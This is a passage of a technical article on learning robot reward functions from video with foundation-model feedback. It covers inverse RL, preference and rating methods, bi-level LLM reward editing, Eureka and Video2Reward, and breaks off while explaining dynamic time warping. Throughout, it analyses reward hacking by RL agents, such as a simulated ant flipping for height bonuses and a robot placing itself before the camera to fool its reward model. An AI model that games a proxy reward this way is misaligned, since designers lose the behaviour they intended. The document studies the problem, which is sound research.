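# Learning reward functions from video demonstrations with foundation-model feedback, and how agents exploit them

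## Rewards, demonstrations and proxies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually comes to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function, and usually a person has to write it. This is easy for a board game, where the rules determine who won, but hard for tasks like folding a cloth or walking like a dog. Engineers working on such tasks combine distances and joint angles into a formula, train the agent, watch the result, then adjust the formula and repeat.

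Showing a task is often easier than specifying it. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to take advantage of this with foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and used for many purposes. The relevant kinds here are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and output text or scores, and large language models (LLMs), which read and write text, including program code. Researchers give such a model a demonstration video, which shows the task done well, have it assess recordings of the agent's own attempts, and turn its assessments into reward. Training on this reward teaches the agent to score well under the model's assessment, which does not always make it better at the task.

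### The reinforcement learning loop

At each time step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment (for a robot, joint positions and perhaps a camera image) and chooses an action $a_t$, such as a set of motor commands. It then receives a reward $r_t$ and finds itself in a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives a probability to each action in each state. One recorded attempt at the task is a rollout. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, write in the standard way:

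$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many rollouts, since both the policy and the environment can be random. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen therefore gets a total of 4. With a discount of 0.9 per room, cleaning the attic first gives 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and cleaning the kitchen first gives 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9, so training will favour starting with the kitchen, even though nobody asked for that order.

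### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning runs the problem backwards: given good behaviour, find a reward function that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell derived three algorithms for this in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A later formulation, which underlies much current work, is the max-min objective of Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They state it in terms of costs. With the signs flipped, and a weight $\beta$ on the last term, it reads

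$$\max_{r}\ \min_{\pi}\ \big[\,J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi) - \beta H(\pi)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $J_r$ is expected return under the candidate reward $r$, and $H(\pi)$ is entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. For a fixed reward, the inner step uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the policy that does best under it, with a small bonus for randomness, and the bracket compares the expert with that policy. The outer step changes the reward to improve the comparison for the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the solution as the reward under which the expert is least suboptimal. *EvIL* (2024) presents the same problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and an adversary chooses rewards that penalise any difference from the expert. Solving the problem takes a lot of computation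 because every change of reward requires another round of reinforcement learning.

Demonstrations do not uniquely determine the reward. If $\beta$ is zero and the reward is constant, every policy has the same return, so the bracket equals zero. No reward can do better, because $\pi$ can always copy the expert. A constant reward is therefore an optimal solution, even though the agent can learn nothing from it. The entropy term helps with this case because it makes a random policy the best one under a constant reward, and a skilled expert does not act randomly. Many other rewards still fit the demonstrations.

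Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish harmless from harmful ambiguity about which reward explains a behaviour. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for the same four states lead to identical behaviour everywhere because they differ only in scale and offset. The ambiguity is harmful when the observed behaviour is optimal under two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, a clip of someone wiping a table fits both a reward for a clean table and a reward for moving a cloth in circles. An agent trained on the cloth reward could keep rubbing one clean spot forever.

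Amin and Singh's remedy is to observe the same expert in several environments that the learner chooses, and they prove that this can remove the harmful part. Someone learning from an internet clip can't choose the environments. The more common response, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), is to add assumptions until only one reward remains. A foundation model in effect supplies such assumptions, since it has learned from its training data that people wipe tables to clean them. It may still apply that knowledge incorrectly to a simulated robot arm.

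### What video adds and what it lacks

The first reason to use video is that there is so much of it. McCarthy and colleagues put the largest open robot dataset of 2024 at about 2 million trajectories. They assume ten seconds per trajectory, which makes about 5,600 hours, a tiny fraction of what YouTube holds. Internet footage also covers household chores, sports and animal movement that no robotics laboratory has recorded.

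But video lacks most of the information that the formulas above require. It doesn't record actions, so a viewer sees the hand turn but not the motor commands that would make a gripper do the same. It also omits forces, touch, the body's sense of its own position, and reward labels. The person or dog on screen has a different body from the robot, and the camera films from a different viewpoint than the robot's. Demonstrations also contain few failures, because people choose ones that show the task done well, so they provide few examples of behavior that the learned reward should score low.

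These gaps matter less for a reward function than for a policy. A policy has to output motor commands, which no footage contains, whereas a reward function can often work from images alone. McCarthy and colleagues therefore suggest that accurate rewards may be easier to learn from video than policies. This only helps where success is visible. For example, a camera can show that a lid is on a jar but not how tightly it is closed.

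Before 2022, researchers built video rewards with purpose-made networks, and much of the work went into overcoming the differences between human and robot footage. Stadie and colleagues (2017) adapted adversarial imitation, a relative of the max-min game, to ignore such differences. Sermanet and colleagues (2018) learned image features that stay the same when the camera moves, and Zakka and colleagues (2021) learned features that stay the same across bodies. The reward could then measure how close the robot's features were to those of the demonstration. Edwards and Isbell (2019) more simply used the number of steps left in the video as a training signal. Concept2Robot (2020) took its reward from a classifier that sorts human clips into 174 kinds of action. *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (2021) introduced DVD, a network that judges whether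 two clips show the same task. DVD did over 20% better on average than Concept2Robot and two other baselines. The paper attributes its advantage over Concept2Robot partly to a little robot footage in the training data. A general-purpose VLM could remove the need for this training.

### Four forms of feedback

A foundation model can assess a rollout with a written critique, a similarity score, a progress or success score, or a preference between two behaviours.

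The critique carries the most information, but an agent needs a numerical reward to maximise, so the text has to be converted into numbers. In *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos* (Mahesheka, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a VLM compares a YouTube clip with a video of the robot, and an LLM uses the VLM's comments to edit a reward function written as a short program.

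Rewards based on similarity scores don't require language. A network converts each video into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, and the reward is the similarity between two embeddings. RoboCLIP (2023) uses this method to compare a rollout with a single demonstration.

A success score records whether the task is complete, such as whether a drawer is open, and is given once, at the end. A progress score measures how far the task has advanced on a scale from 0 to 1. It can be given at every moment, so the agent has a reward to increase long before it first succeeds.

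Preferences take the most machinery to turn into a reward. The standard example is RL-VLM-F, which Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, built around a text description of the goal. (It uses no demonstration video, but the method of comparison would be the same with one.) The agent acts and stores camera images. Every so often the system draws random pairs of images and asks a VLM to describe how well each one achieves the goal, then asks it to name the better one or answer that it sees no difference. The system throws the undecided pairs away and fits a reward function $r_\psi$ to the rest with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

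$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t^1)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t^0)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t r_\psi(s_t^1)\right)}$$

The left side is the probability that behaviour $\sigma^1$ is preferred to $\sigma^0$. In RL-VLM-F each behaviour is a single image, so each sum has one term. If the reward function gives one image a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1, the formula predicts that the first is preferred about 73% of the time. Training adjusts $\psi$ until the predictions match the VLM's labels. The system then recomputes the reward of all stored experience, and the agent continues learning. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every image's reward would not change it. Preferences therefore also leave the reward function partly ambiguous.

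Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to folding a cloth, mostly with Google's Gemini-Pro as the judge. It outperformed every other method that used the same inputs. On six of the seven tasks, it matched or surpassed an agent whose preference labels came from the benchmark's own reward function. Agents trained on similarity scores between image and text solved only the pole-balancing task. The VLM's labels were more accurate when the two images differed more in progress. In the three tabletop tasks, the experimenters made labelling easier by turning the robot arm transparent, so that the images showed only the drawer, ball or cube. This is easy in a simulator but would require image editing with a real robot.

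Asking the VLM for a plain score between 0 and 1 did worse on every task. On the drawer task, the reward learned from those scores stayed at zero throughout, probably because most early attempts were poor and so most scores were 0, which meant a network could keep its error small by always predicting 0.

It would be natural to conclude that models compare better than they grade. ERL-VLM, by Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, complicates that. It goes back to grading single behaviours, but on a coarse scale such as "bad", "average" and "good". Their case against pairs is that each comparison carries little information and costs two behaviours' worth of input, and that a VLM faced with two equally bad attempts may invent a winner. The reward function has to reproduce the ratings,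 with the probability of class $i$ given by

$$P_\sigma(i) \propto \exp\left(-\big(\tilde R(\sigma)-\bar R_i\big)\big(\tilde R(\sigma)-\bar R_{i+1}\big)\right)$$

where $\tilde R(\sigma)$ is the predicted return of the behaviour, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\bar R_i$ and $\bar R_{i+1}$ are the lower and upper edges of the class. When the return falls between the edges, the two brackets have opposite signs, the exponent is positive, and that class becomes the most likely.

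A reward function fitted naively to these ratings fails much as the plain scores did, because "bad" ratings far outnumber the others early in training and the function ends up predicting "bad" everywhere. Luu and colleagues therefore put examples of every class into each training batch, gave rare classes more weight, and replaced the usual error measure with one that tolerates wrong labels better. ERL-VLM then beat all its baselines on six of seven task groups. In simulated kitchens, with a limit of 75 queries per task, RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing. On a real robot arm, a policy trained with ERL-VLM's reward opened a drawer in 60% of trials, against 37% with a reward for success alone and 23% for direct imitation. Using four rating classes instead of two or three made results worse on both tasks tested. The weakness of the plain scores in 2024 therefore probably had as much to do with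 imbalanced data and a needlessly fine scale as with grading itself, though the newer experiments also used a newer model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Every reward described so far is a proxy for the true reward, which measures what the designers want and which the agent usually cannot see during training. The agent trains on the proxy instead, whether a person wrote it or a model's judgements produced it. Hand-written rewards can also fail to match what the designers want. On a task of sweeping a cube into a hole, RL-VLM-F did better than the agent trained on preferences from the official reward. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the official formula also rewards grasping the cube, which the task does not require.

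Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true reward, or even lower it. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of when this danger exists. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

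In other words, a proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. In the cleaning robot example, if cleaning each of the three rooms has a true reward of 1, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is incomplete but safe, because no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2).

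Their general result is that if the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. The constant reward that fits every demonstration is therefore the only proxy that is always safe, but it is just as useless here. The definition is deliberately strict, because it counts a pair of rewards as hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even if training would never find that change. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses. This definition covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts such a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. It is probably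 more useful to an engineer who already has a working robot.

Common usage is wider than either definition. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, include cases where a model maximises the proxy without fulfilling the intent of the task. By this usage, an agent that earns full reward while achieving nothing is reward hacking, even if it does no damage. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hacking can begin late and suddenly. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which proxy and true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also cite a robot that learned to place itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, which fooled the reward model.

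That robot's reward was a false positive, a reward for behaviour that did not achieve the task. A false negative is a success that receives no reward. How much harm either does depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an untrained agent makes 1,000 attempts and 10 of them work, and the judge misses one success in ten and wrongly passes one failure in twenty. It will reward 9 successes and about 50 failures. Although the judge is right about 95% of the time, more than four-fifths of its rewards go to failed attempts, and training will reinforce those attempts.

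## Rewriting reward code after comparing internet clips with the agent's own video

In October 2024, Mahesheka and colleagues first published their method, which uses a VLM's written critiques to edit a short reward program. People can read the program, so when training goes wrong, they can work out which line the agent exploited. The paper's appendix includes the critiques and reward code from two runs, which is enough to do this.

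### One optimisation problem inside another

Suppose $\mathcal{D}^e$ is the expert's video and $R$ is a candidate reward. Training on $R$ produces a policy $\pi_R$, the policy produces a rollout $\xi(\pi_R)$, and a simulated camera turns the rollout into a video $\mathcal{D}(\xi(\pi_R))$. The problem is then

$$\min_{R}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{D}^e,\ \mathcal{D}(\xi(\pi_R))\big)\Big] \quad\text{where}\quad \pi_R = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

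The imitation loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the robot's video differs from the expert's. The outer problem is to find the reward that makes this loss small. The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward. The method is called "bi-level" because the inner problem is nested inside the outer one.

If every step were differentiable, the chain rule from calculus would give the direction in which to change the reward:

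$$\nabla_R \mathcal{L} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi(\pi_R)}\cdot\frac{\partial \xi(\pi_R)}{\partial R}$$

The first factor is the change in the loss when the behaviour changes, and the second is the change in the behaviour when the reward changes. Both are hard to obtain for an internet clip. The first requires a formula for the mismatch between, say, a living spider and a simulated robot filmed from another angle. The second requires differentiating through an entire training run. Mahesheka and colleagues replace both with text. For the first, the VLM describes how the robot should move differently. For the second, the LLM works out which code changes would make it move that way.

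The critique is a gradient only by analogy. A small enough step against a real gradient is guaranteed to reduce the loss, but a critique has no step size and no such guarantee. The procedure also never computes $\mathcal{L}$, so it has no numerical measure of whether an edit made the imitation better or worse.

### The loop

The user supplies a clip, the name of the animal and a one-line description of the task. The rest is automatic:

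1. The VLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, watches the clip and writes a short account of the task, with the three components it considers most important for a reward.
2. The LLM, GPT-4o, reads this account together with the simulator's source code and writes the first reward function, $R_0$. If the code crashes, the LLM receives the error message and repairs it.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, trains a policy on the current reward, and the simulator records a video of the result.
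4. The VLM receives the video, the reward code and a log of how each component's value changed during training. It lists the problems it finds, then suggests components to rewrite, remove or add.
5. The LLM edits $R_i$ into $R_{i+1}$, and the loop returns to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds (five in the experiments), the algorithm returns the latest reward without checking that it is better than the previous one. In the published pseudocode, the last edit comes after the last training run, so no agent has trained on the returned reward.

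The VLM's instructions also include the simulator's code and tell it to limit its suggestions "at any cost" to what that data can support. This restriction makes sense because the LLM can't reward a quantity that the simulator doesn't expose, but it means the reward may never account for some visible faults.

### Three rewards for a jumping ant

In the first printed run, the robot is Ant, a simulated body with four legs, and the clip shows jumping spiders in slow motion. The task is to move forward in high jumps like the spider's. From the VLM's first description, which recommended rewarding long jumps, smooth landings and steady progress, the LLM wrote a program that amounts to

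$$R_0 = \max\big(0,\ 0.1\,v_x + 0.1\,v_x\,[v_z > 1] + u - \lVert\dot q\rVert\big)$$

Here $v_x$ is forward speed, $v_z$ is upward speed, and $\lVert\dot q\rVert$ is the combined speed of the leg joints. The uprightness $u$ is 1 when the torso is level and −1 when it is upside down. The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the second term is a bonus for moving forward while rising quickly.

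The trained ant vibrated in place because the formula rewards standing still more than jumping. An ant that stands level and still receives 1 at every step, all of it from $u$. If it instead jumps forward at 2 metres per second while each of its eight joints turns at 1 radian per second, the speed and jump terms add 0.4, but the joint penalty is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. The total is negative, so the code replaces it with 0. This cutoff makes it harder for the ant to learn to jump, because every vigorous movement receives exactly 0 and a promising jump scores no better than a clumsy one. The LLM had also mistranslated the VLM's suggestion to penalise hard landings, writing a penalty on joint speed at all times instead.

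The VLM reported that the ant was "not jumping at all". It suggested lowering the threshold for upward speed, removing or weakening the landing penalty, and adding a bonus for height. It did not mention the uprightness term, which was the one the ant was collecting, but removing the penalty was enough to make movement worthwhile. The second version was

$$R_1 = \max\big(0,\ 0.1\,v_x + v_x\,[v_z > 0.5] + [h > 0.5] + u\big)$$

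with $h$ the height of the torso. The LLM had also made the jump bonus ten times larger, which the critique had not suggested.

This time the ant threw itself into the air and flipped. An ant that walks at 2 metres per second with its torso level earns 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 per step. An ant that tumbles through the air at the same speed has an average uprightness of roughly zero, but it earns 0.2 + 2 + 1 = 3.2 per step on the way up and 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 on the way down, while it is still above the height threshold. The tumbling ant therefore never earns less than the walking one. The height and jump bonuses together more than made up for the lost uprightness, and no term penalised spinning.

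The VLM noticed the flips. It suggested a penalty on rotation, a jump reward that favoured forward movement, and removal of the height bonus, which it called redundant. Removing that bonus was right, though the reason was wrong: the bonus was paying the ant for time in the air whichever way up it was. The third version was

$$R_2 = \max\big(0,\ 1.1\,v_x + 0.5\,v_z + u - 0.1\,\lVert\omega\rVert\big)$$

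where $\lVert\omega\rVert$ is the torso's total rotation speed. An ant that turns over once per second now loses about 0.6 per step, as well as the uprightness it gives up.

The third version of the reward no longer favours flipping, but it is unclear whether it favours jumping. Vertical velocity is positive as the ant rises and negative as it falls, so the $0.5\,v_z$ term adds up to about zero over a complete jump. The remaining terms mostly reward moving forward quickly while level. Mahesheka and colleagues report that their ant learned to crouch before it jumped, as the spider does. The third version does not directly reward crouching, so the behaviour probably came from later edits or another run, though hopping may just be this robot's fastest way to travel.

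In both rounds, a critic could spot the fault on video without noticing subtle details of motion, because an ant that trembles or somersaults looks nothing like a jumping spider. The printed critiques don't describe any specific difference between the ant and the spider in the clip. A VLM that had read only the one-line task description could plausibly have written them.

### A forward lean that the code did not reward

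The second printed run contains an error that is much harder to spot. A simulated humanoid has to run as fast as possible with the gait of a man filmed running on a beach. After the first round, the VLM's feedback was that the robot bent too far forward, shuffled and swung its arms too high. After the second, the feedback was that the torso was now too upright and the arms were outstretched. It included a suggested reward for a slight forward lean, calculated from the torso's pitch angle.

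The LLM wrote a term called `lean_reward`. The line above it defines `torso_pitch`, but what it reads from the simulator is the rate at which the torso rotates about its sideways axis:

$$\text{lean reward} = 2 \cdot \text{clip}(\omega_y,\ -0.1,\ 0.1)$$

The clip function limits values to the stated range. A robot that holds a steady lean of ten degrees has a rotation rate of zero, so it earns nothing from this term, the same as a robot running upright. A torso tipping forward at 0.1 radians per second, about six degrees per second, earns the maximum of 0.2 whatever its angle, even if it started out leaning backwards. A robot could exploit the term by tipping forward slowly and jerking back quickly, because it would spend most of its time earning the maximum and the clip would limit the penalty for the jerk. This is unlikely, since other penalties on rotation reduce the gain and the amounts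 are small next to the reward for speed. More likely, the robot has no lasting incentive to lean, even though the code and its comments suggest that it does.

The function could have measured the lean correctly with one line of code. It already receives the direction the top of the torso points, and the forward component of that direction measures the lean. The previous round's code had also named rotation rates `roll` and `pitch`. The VLM received that code when it wrote its next critique but did not comment on it.

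Other terms in the run have similar faults. The VLM suggested penalising the rotation speed of the arms, but the LLM's penalty uses the rotation speed of the torso, so the robot can wave its arms freely. In the same edit, the LLM made two changes, neither of which was in the critique. It cut the weight on forward speed from 10 to 2 and changed the penalty on motor commands from 0.1 times their absolute size to 10 times their square. Before the edit, a robot running at 5 metres per second with ten of its motor commands at size 0.5 would have earned 50 for speed and lost 0.5 for effort. After it, the same robot would earn 10 and lose 25, so it would score worse than if it barely moved.

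The reward code never gained a term specifically for the shuffling. Both of the VLM's critiques mentioned the problem, and the first noted that the feet stayed on the ground, but the VLM's suggestions concerned posture, arms and stability. This may be because the VLM was instructed to keep to simple components and the listed variables, although the humanoid's simulator does expose force sensors that could probably have detected whether a foot was on the ground.

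*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, states that feedback in this kind of system must compile, run, and accurately reflect the original intent. Error messages enforce the first two requirements. In the bi-level loop, only the next critique could enforce the third, and it depends on the same VLM that missed the misnamed variable before.

### Eureka and its fitness functions

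Mahesheka and colleagues compare their method mainly with *Eureka*, which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced a year earlier. Eureka also has an LLM write and edit reward code, but it uses no VLM or video. Instead, a person supplies in advance a fitness function $F$ that measures success, such as forward speed or whether a hand has turned a cup. The goal is to find a reward $R$ that maximises $F(\mathcal{A}(R))$, where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy produced by training on $R$. The fitness function may itself be a poor reward, for example because it stays at zero until the agent first succeeds. In that case, the reward code has to guide the agent to its first success.

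In Eureka, an LLM, originally GPT-4, reads the simulator's code and a description of the task and writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy on each and scores it with $F$. The LLM then receives the best reward and a "reward reflection", a text summary of how each reward component and the fitness score changed during training. It uses these to write 16 new candidates. After five rounds, Eureka returns the reward with the highest fitness score from any round, so a bad edit wastes computing time but can't replace a better earlier reward.

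Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Without the reflection, when the LLM received only the fitness score, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. The reflection's component values offer some clues about why a reward failed, which the fitness score alone does not.

Everything still depends on $F$, which may leave out much of what people want. Ma and colleagues showed this with a variant of the running humanoid experiment in which a person watched the robot and wrote the critique in place of the automatic summary. The resulting robot ran a little more slowly than the one selected for its fitness score, but most of the 20 people who compared the two videos preferred it. That variant is the closest predecessor of the bi-level method, in which a VLM replaces the person.

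### Five tasks and a hand-tuned score

Mahesheka and colleagues tested their method with clips of 10 to 15 seconds from YouTube and the stock-footage site Pexels, each chosen to show one animal or person clearly. Every method ran five times on each task, with up to five rounds of edits per run. For Eureka, the experimenters wrote or adapted these fitness functions:

| Task | Robot | Fitness function for Eureka |
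|---|---|---|
| Spider walking | Ant | Forward speed |
| Spider jumping | Ant | Forward speed plus the size of the vertical speed |
| Human running | Humanoid | Forward speed |
| Landing in a split | Humanoid | Deviation of both hip angles from 90 degrees, plus the bend in both knees |
| Dog hopping | ANYmal, a four-legged robot | Minus the errors in linear and angular velocity |

For each task, an expert tuned a score by trial and error until a robot trained directly on it reproduced the key features of the clip. This score was the main measure of success. Results are given as fractions of that robot's score, so 1 means equally good. Ten people also watched the robots and rated their similarity to the clip from 0 to 5.

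The bi-level method beat Eureka on all five tasks, but that comparison establishes little about the value of the critiques, because Eureka had no information about the clip beyond what the fitness function captured. The fitness function for running measures only speed, so it does not favour a robot that runs like the man on the beach. The function for dog hopping does not measure hopping. The function for the split, as printed, increases as the legs move away from a split. Eureka maximises its fitness function, so unless a minus sign was lost in print, it was searching for the opposite of the task. Mahesheka and colleagues themselves call such functions rudimentary and say that agents exploit them.

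They therefore added a much better comparison, Eureka-GT, whose fitness function is the same hand-tuned score that decides the result. The bi-level method still did better, and it trained only one policy per round, against four for Eureka-GT and eight for ordinary Eureka. A plausible explanation is that selection can only choose among the candidates the LLM writes, whereas a critique gives the LLM something specific to fix. However, both versions of Eureka ran with far fewer candidates than the original's 16 per round, and larger batches might have narrowed the gap.

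The hand-tuned score also has a weakness, because the same team designed both it and the method, using the same kind of simulator quantities. The human ratings are a useful check. Raters always put the robot trained on the hand-tuned score at or near the top, and they preferred the bi-level method to Eureka, in agreement with the score. Ten raters are enough to confirm a large difference in likeness, but not a small one. The score also shows that a patient expert could write a good reward for each of these tasks, so the experiments mainly demonstrate that the method saves labour.

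In another comparison, a person wrote the critiques instead of the VLM, and the LLM still edited the code. Performance was about the same, which suggests that the VLM was not the bottleneck on these tasks. The LLM might have been, since it made errors translating critiques into code in the humanoid run, and better critiques help little if the code does not implement them.

No experiment tested the method without the internet clip, for example by giving the VLM only the robot's video and the task description. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of the demonstration from the benefit of visual feedback in general.

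### Written critique as a search direction

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) had already treated criticism as a kind of gradient, a term it uses as a metaphor. The method passes written feedback backwards through a chain of models, so that a comment on the final answer becomes a comment on the prompt that led to it. It improved computer programs, prompts, molecules and radiotherapy plans, but these results don't show whether the content of the feedback caused the improvement.

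Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether textual feedback behaves like a gradient. They had a model revise its own prompt for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, using feedback on its answers. In some runs they replaced the correct answers with wrong ones, so the feedback encouraged mistakes. If the feedback behaved like a gradient, the resulting prompts should have performed much worse, but they found no significant drop. They attribute this to the revisions mostly adding general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely using anything specific to a question.

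The same doubt applies here, although a reward function differs from a prompt and "the ant is flipping" is far more specific than general advice. An LLM given its own reward code and asked to improve it may fix some faults whatever the critique contains. Mahesheka and colleagues did not run the obvious test, which is to give the LLM critiques of a different robot's video. They do show the hand-tuned score rising over successive rounds on two of the tasks, but this could happen either because the critiques are useful or because the LLM improves its code without their help.

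The VLM's ability to notice differences between videos also limits the method. For *Video Action Differencing*, Burgess, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 549 pairs of videos in which people perform the same action, such as a squat, a dive or a surgical knot. They gave several models a specific difference, such as a deeper squat, and asked which video it applied to. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the critic in the bi-level method, did best but was right only 57.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to find the differences itself, it found 28.3% of those that human annotators had marked.

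These pairs are harder to compare than a somersaulting ant and a spider. In the same tests, models did well on large differences visible in most frames and badly on differences that depend on a precise moment. The critic is therefore probably most reliable early in training, when the robot fails in obvious ways, and least reliable once the robot resembles the demonstration and only details need correcting. A mistaken edit can also do the most damage at that later stage, and the bi-level loop keeps every edit.

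### Later versions of the loop

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are now several generations old, and later systems have changed both the models and the loop. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLM critic and an LLM programmer to control a simulated human body with 700 muscles. The goal is given as a line of text, with no demonstration video. The VLM compares each new video with the best one so far, and the system keeps the new reward only if the motion has improved. To reduce errors, the system collects several assessments from the VLM. On flat, sloped and rough ground, bodies trained this way walked further in ten seconds than those trained with a version of Eureka that received text summaries instead of video.

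This check is only as reliable as the VLM's judgment. Random errors tend to average out over repeated assessments, but if the VLM consistently prefers a motion that merely looks right, the loop will keep it. GRACE and Video2Reward instead check reward code against measured motion or a fitness score.

Soedarmadji and colleagues also tried using one model for both jobs, but it often produced invalid or incomplete code. Mahesheka and colleagues had found a similar problem on spider walking and human running, where a VLM that wrote the reward updates itself did clearly worse than the pair of models. They credit the pair's advantage to each model specialising in its part. A simpler explanation is that the VLMs of the time were poor programmers. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 as both critic and programmer, and the system works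 well.

Lee and colleagues' experiments also provide the best evidence so far that it helps to let the critic see the robot. Their system, RDA, splits a written instruction into subtasks, trains several candidate rewards per round, and has GPT-5 watch the rollouts and grade each subtask. For comparison, they reran Eureka with the same model and computing budget. Eureka succeeded slightly more often on four humanoid tasks, but even with a newer LLM, it still did not account for how the robot reached its goal. When the instruction was to push a package to a target, Eureka's robot threw the package there. A second model, GPT-4.1, rated how closely the videos followed the instructions on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave RDA 0.70 and Eureka 0.47. On twelve simpler tabletop tasks, the difference was much smaller, 0.95 against 0.87.

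RDA's robot first learned a different shortcut. It leaned its torso against the package and pushed, which satisfied the success test but not the instruction to use both hands. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact from the video and the reward log, then rewrote the code to multiply the reward for moving the package by the contact of whichever hand is touching it less, so that reward is zero if either hand is off the package. This fix is more robust than the ones in the ant run, which added the terms together, so a large bonus for one could make up for failing at another. Over successive rounds, the rating for this task rose from 0.30 to 0.68, while the success rate had already reached 100% near the start.

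Lee and colleagues also measured the effect of training more than one candidate per round. On the package task and a charger-plugging task, going from one candidate to eight raised the average success rate from 20% to 100% and the rating from 0.46 to 0.84. The bi-level method trains one candidate per round, so it would probably have performed considerably better with more. Training eight candidates requires eight full training runs per round. The ratings are based on a model's assessment of video, so they would not reflect any fault that both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 miss.

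## Checking reward code against measured motion or a fitness score

In the bi-level method, only the VLM's next critique can catch a bad edit to the reward code. Other systems also have a language model write reward code from demonstrations, but they use numbers computed by a program: a robot's joint positions, the times its feet touch the ground, or a score for how well the code distinguishes expert behaviour from other behaviour. These numbers don't depend on a VLM's interpretation of a video, though they can still omit something important.

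### From a clip to joint trajectories

*Video2Reward* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) turns the clip into coordinates before the LLM receives anything. A pose estimator, a network that locates body parts in images, marks the animal's or person's joints in regularly spaced frames. Two or three seconds of video are enough to cover two or three strides. When the camera moves, the system measures positions relative to a box around the animal instead of the whole frame. This cancels the camera's motion but also discards the animal's travel across the ground, so the coordinates describe how the limbs move but not how fast the body advances.

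The LLM receives the coordinates as text, along with the simulator's code and a one-line task description. The four-legged ANYmal has to follow randomly chosen velocities, and a humanoid has to run as fast as possible. As in Eureka, the LLM writes 16 candidate rewards in each of five rounds, and the system trains a policy on each candidate.

The best policy of the round then moves in the simulator while the system records the same joints on the robot. It projects these positions onto a plane, finds the length of a stride from how often the motion repeats, and cuts the recording into pieces of two strides. Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares each piece with the clip. If $p_i$ is a joint's position at step $i$ on the robot and $q_j$ its position in frame $j$ of the clip, the total distance builds up by

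$$D(i,j) = \lVert p_i - q_j\rVert + \min\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

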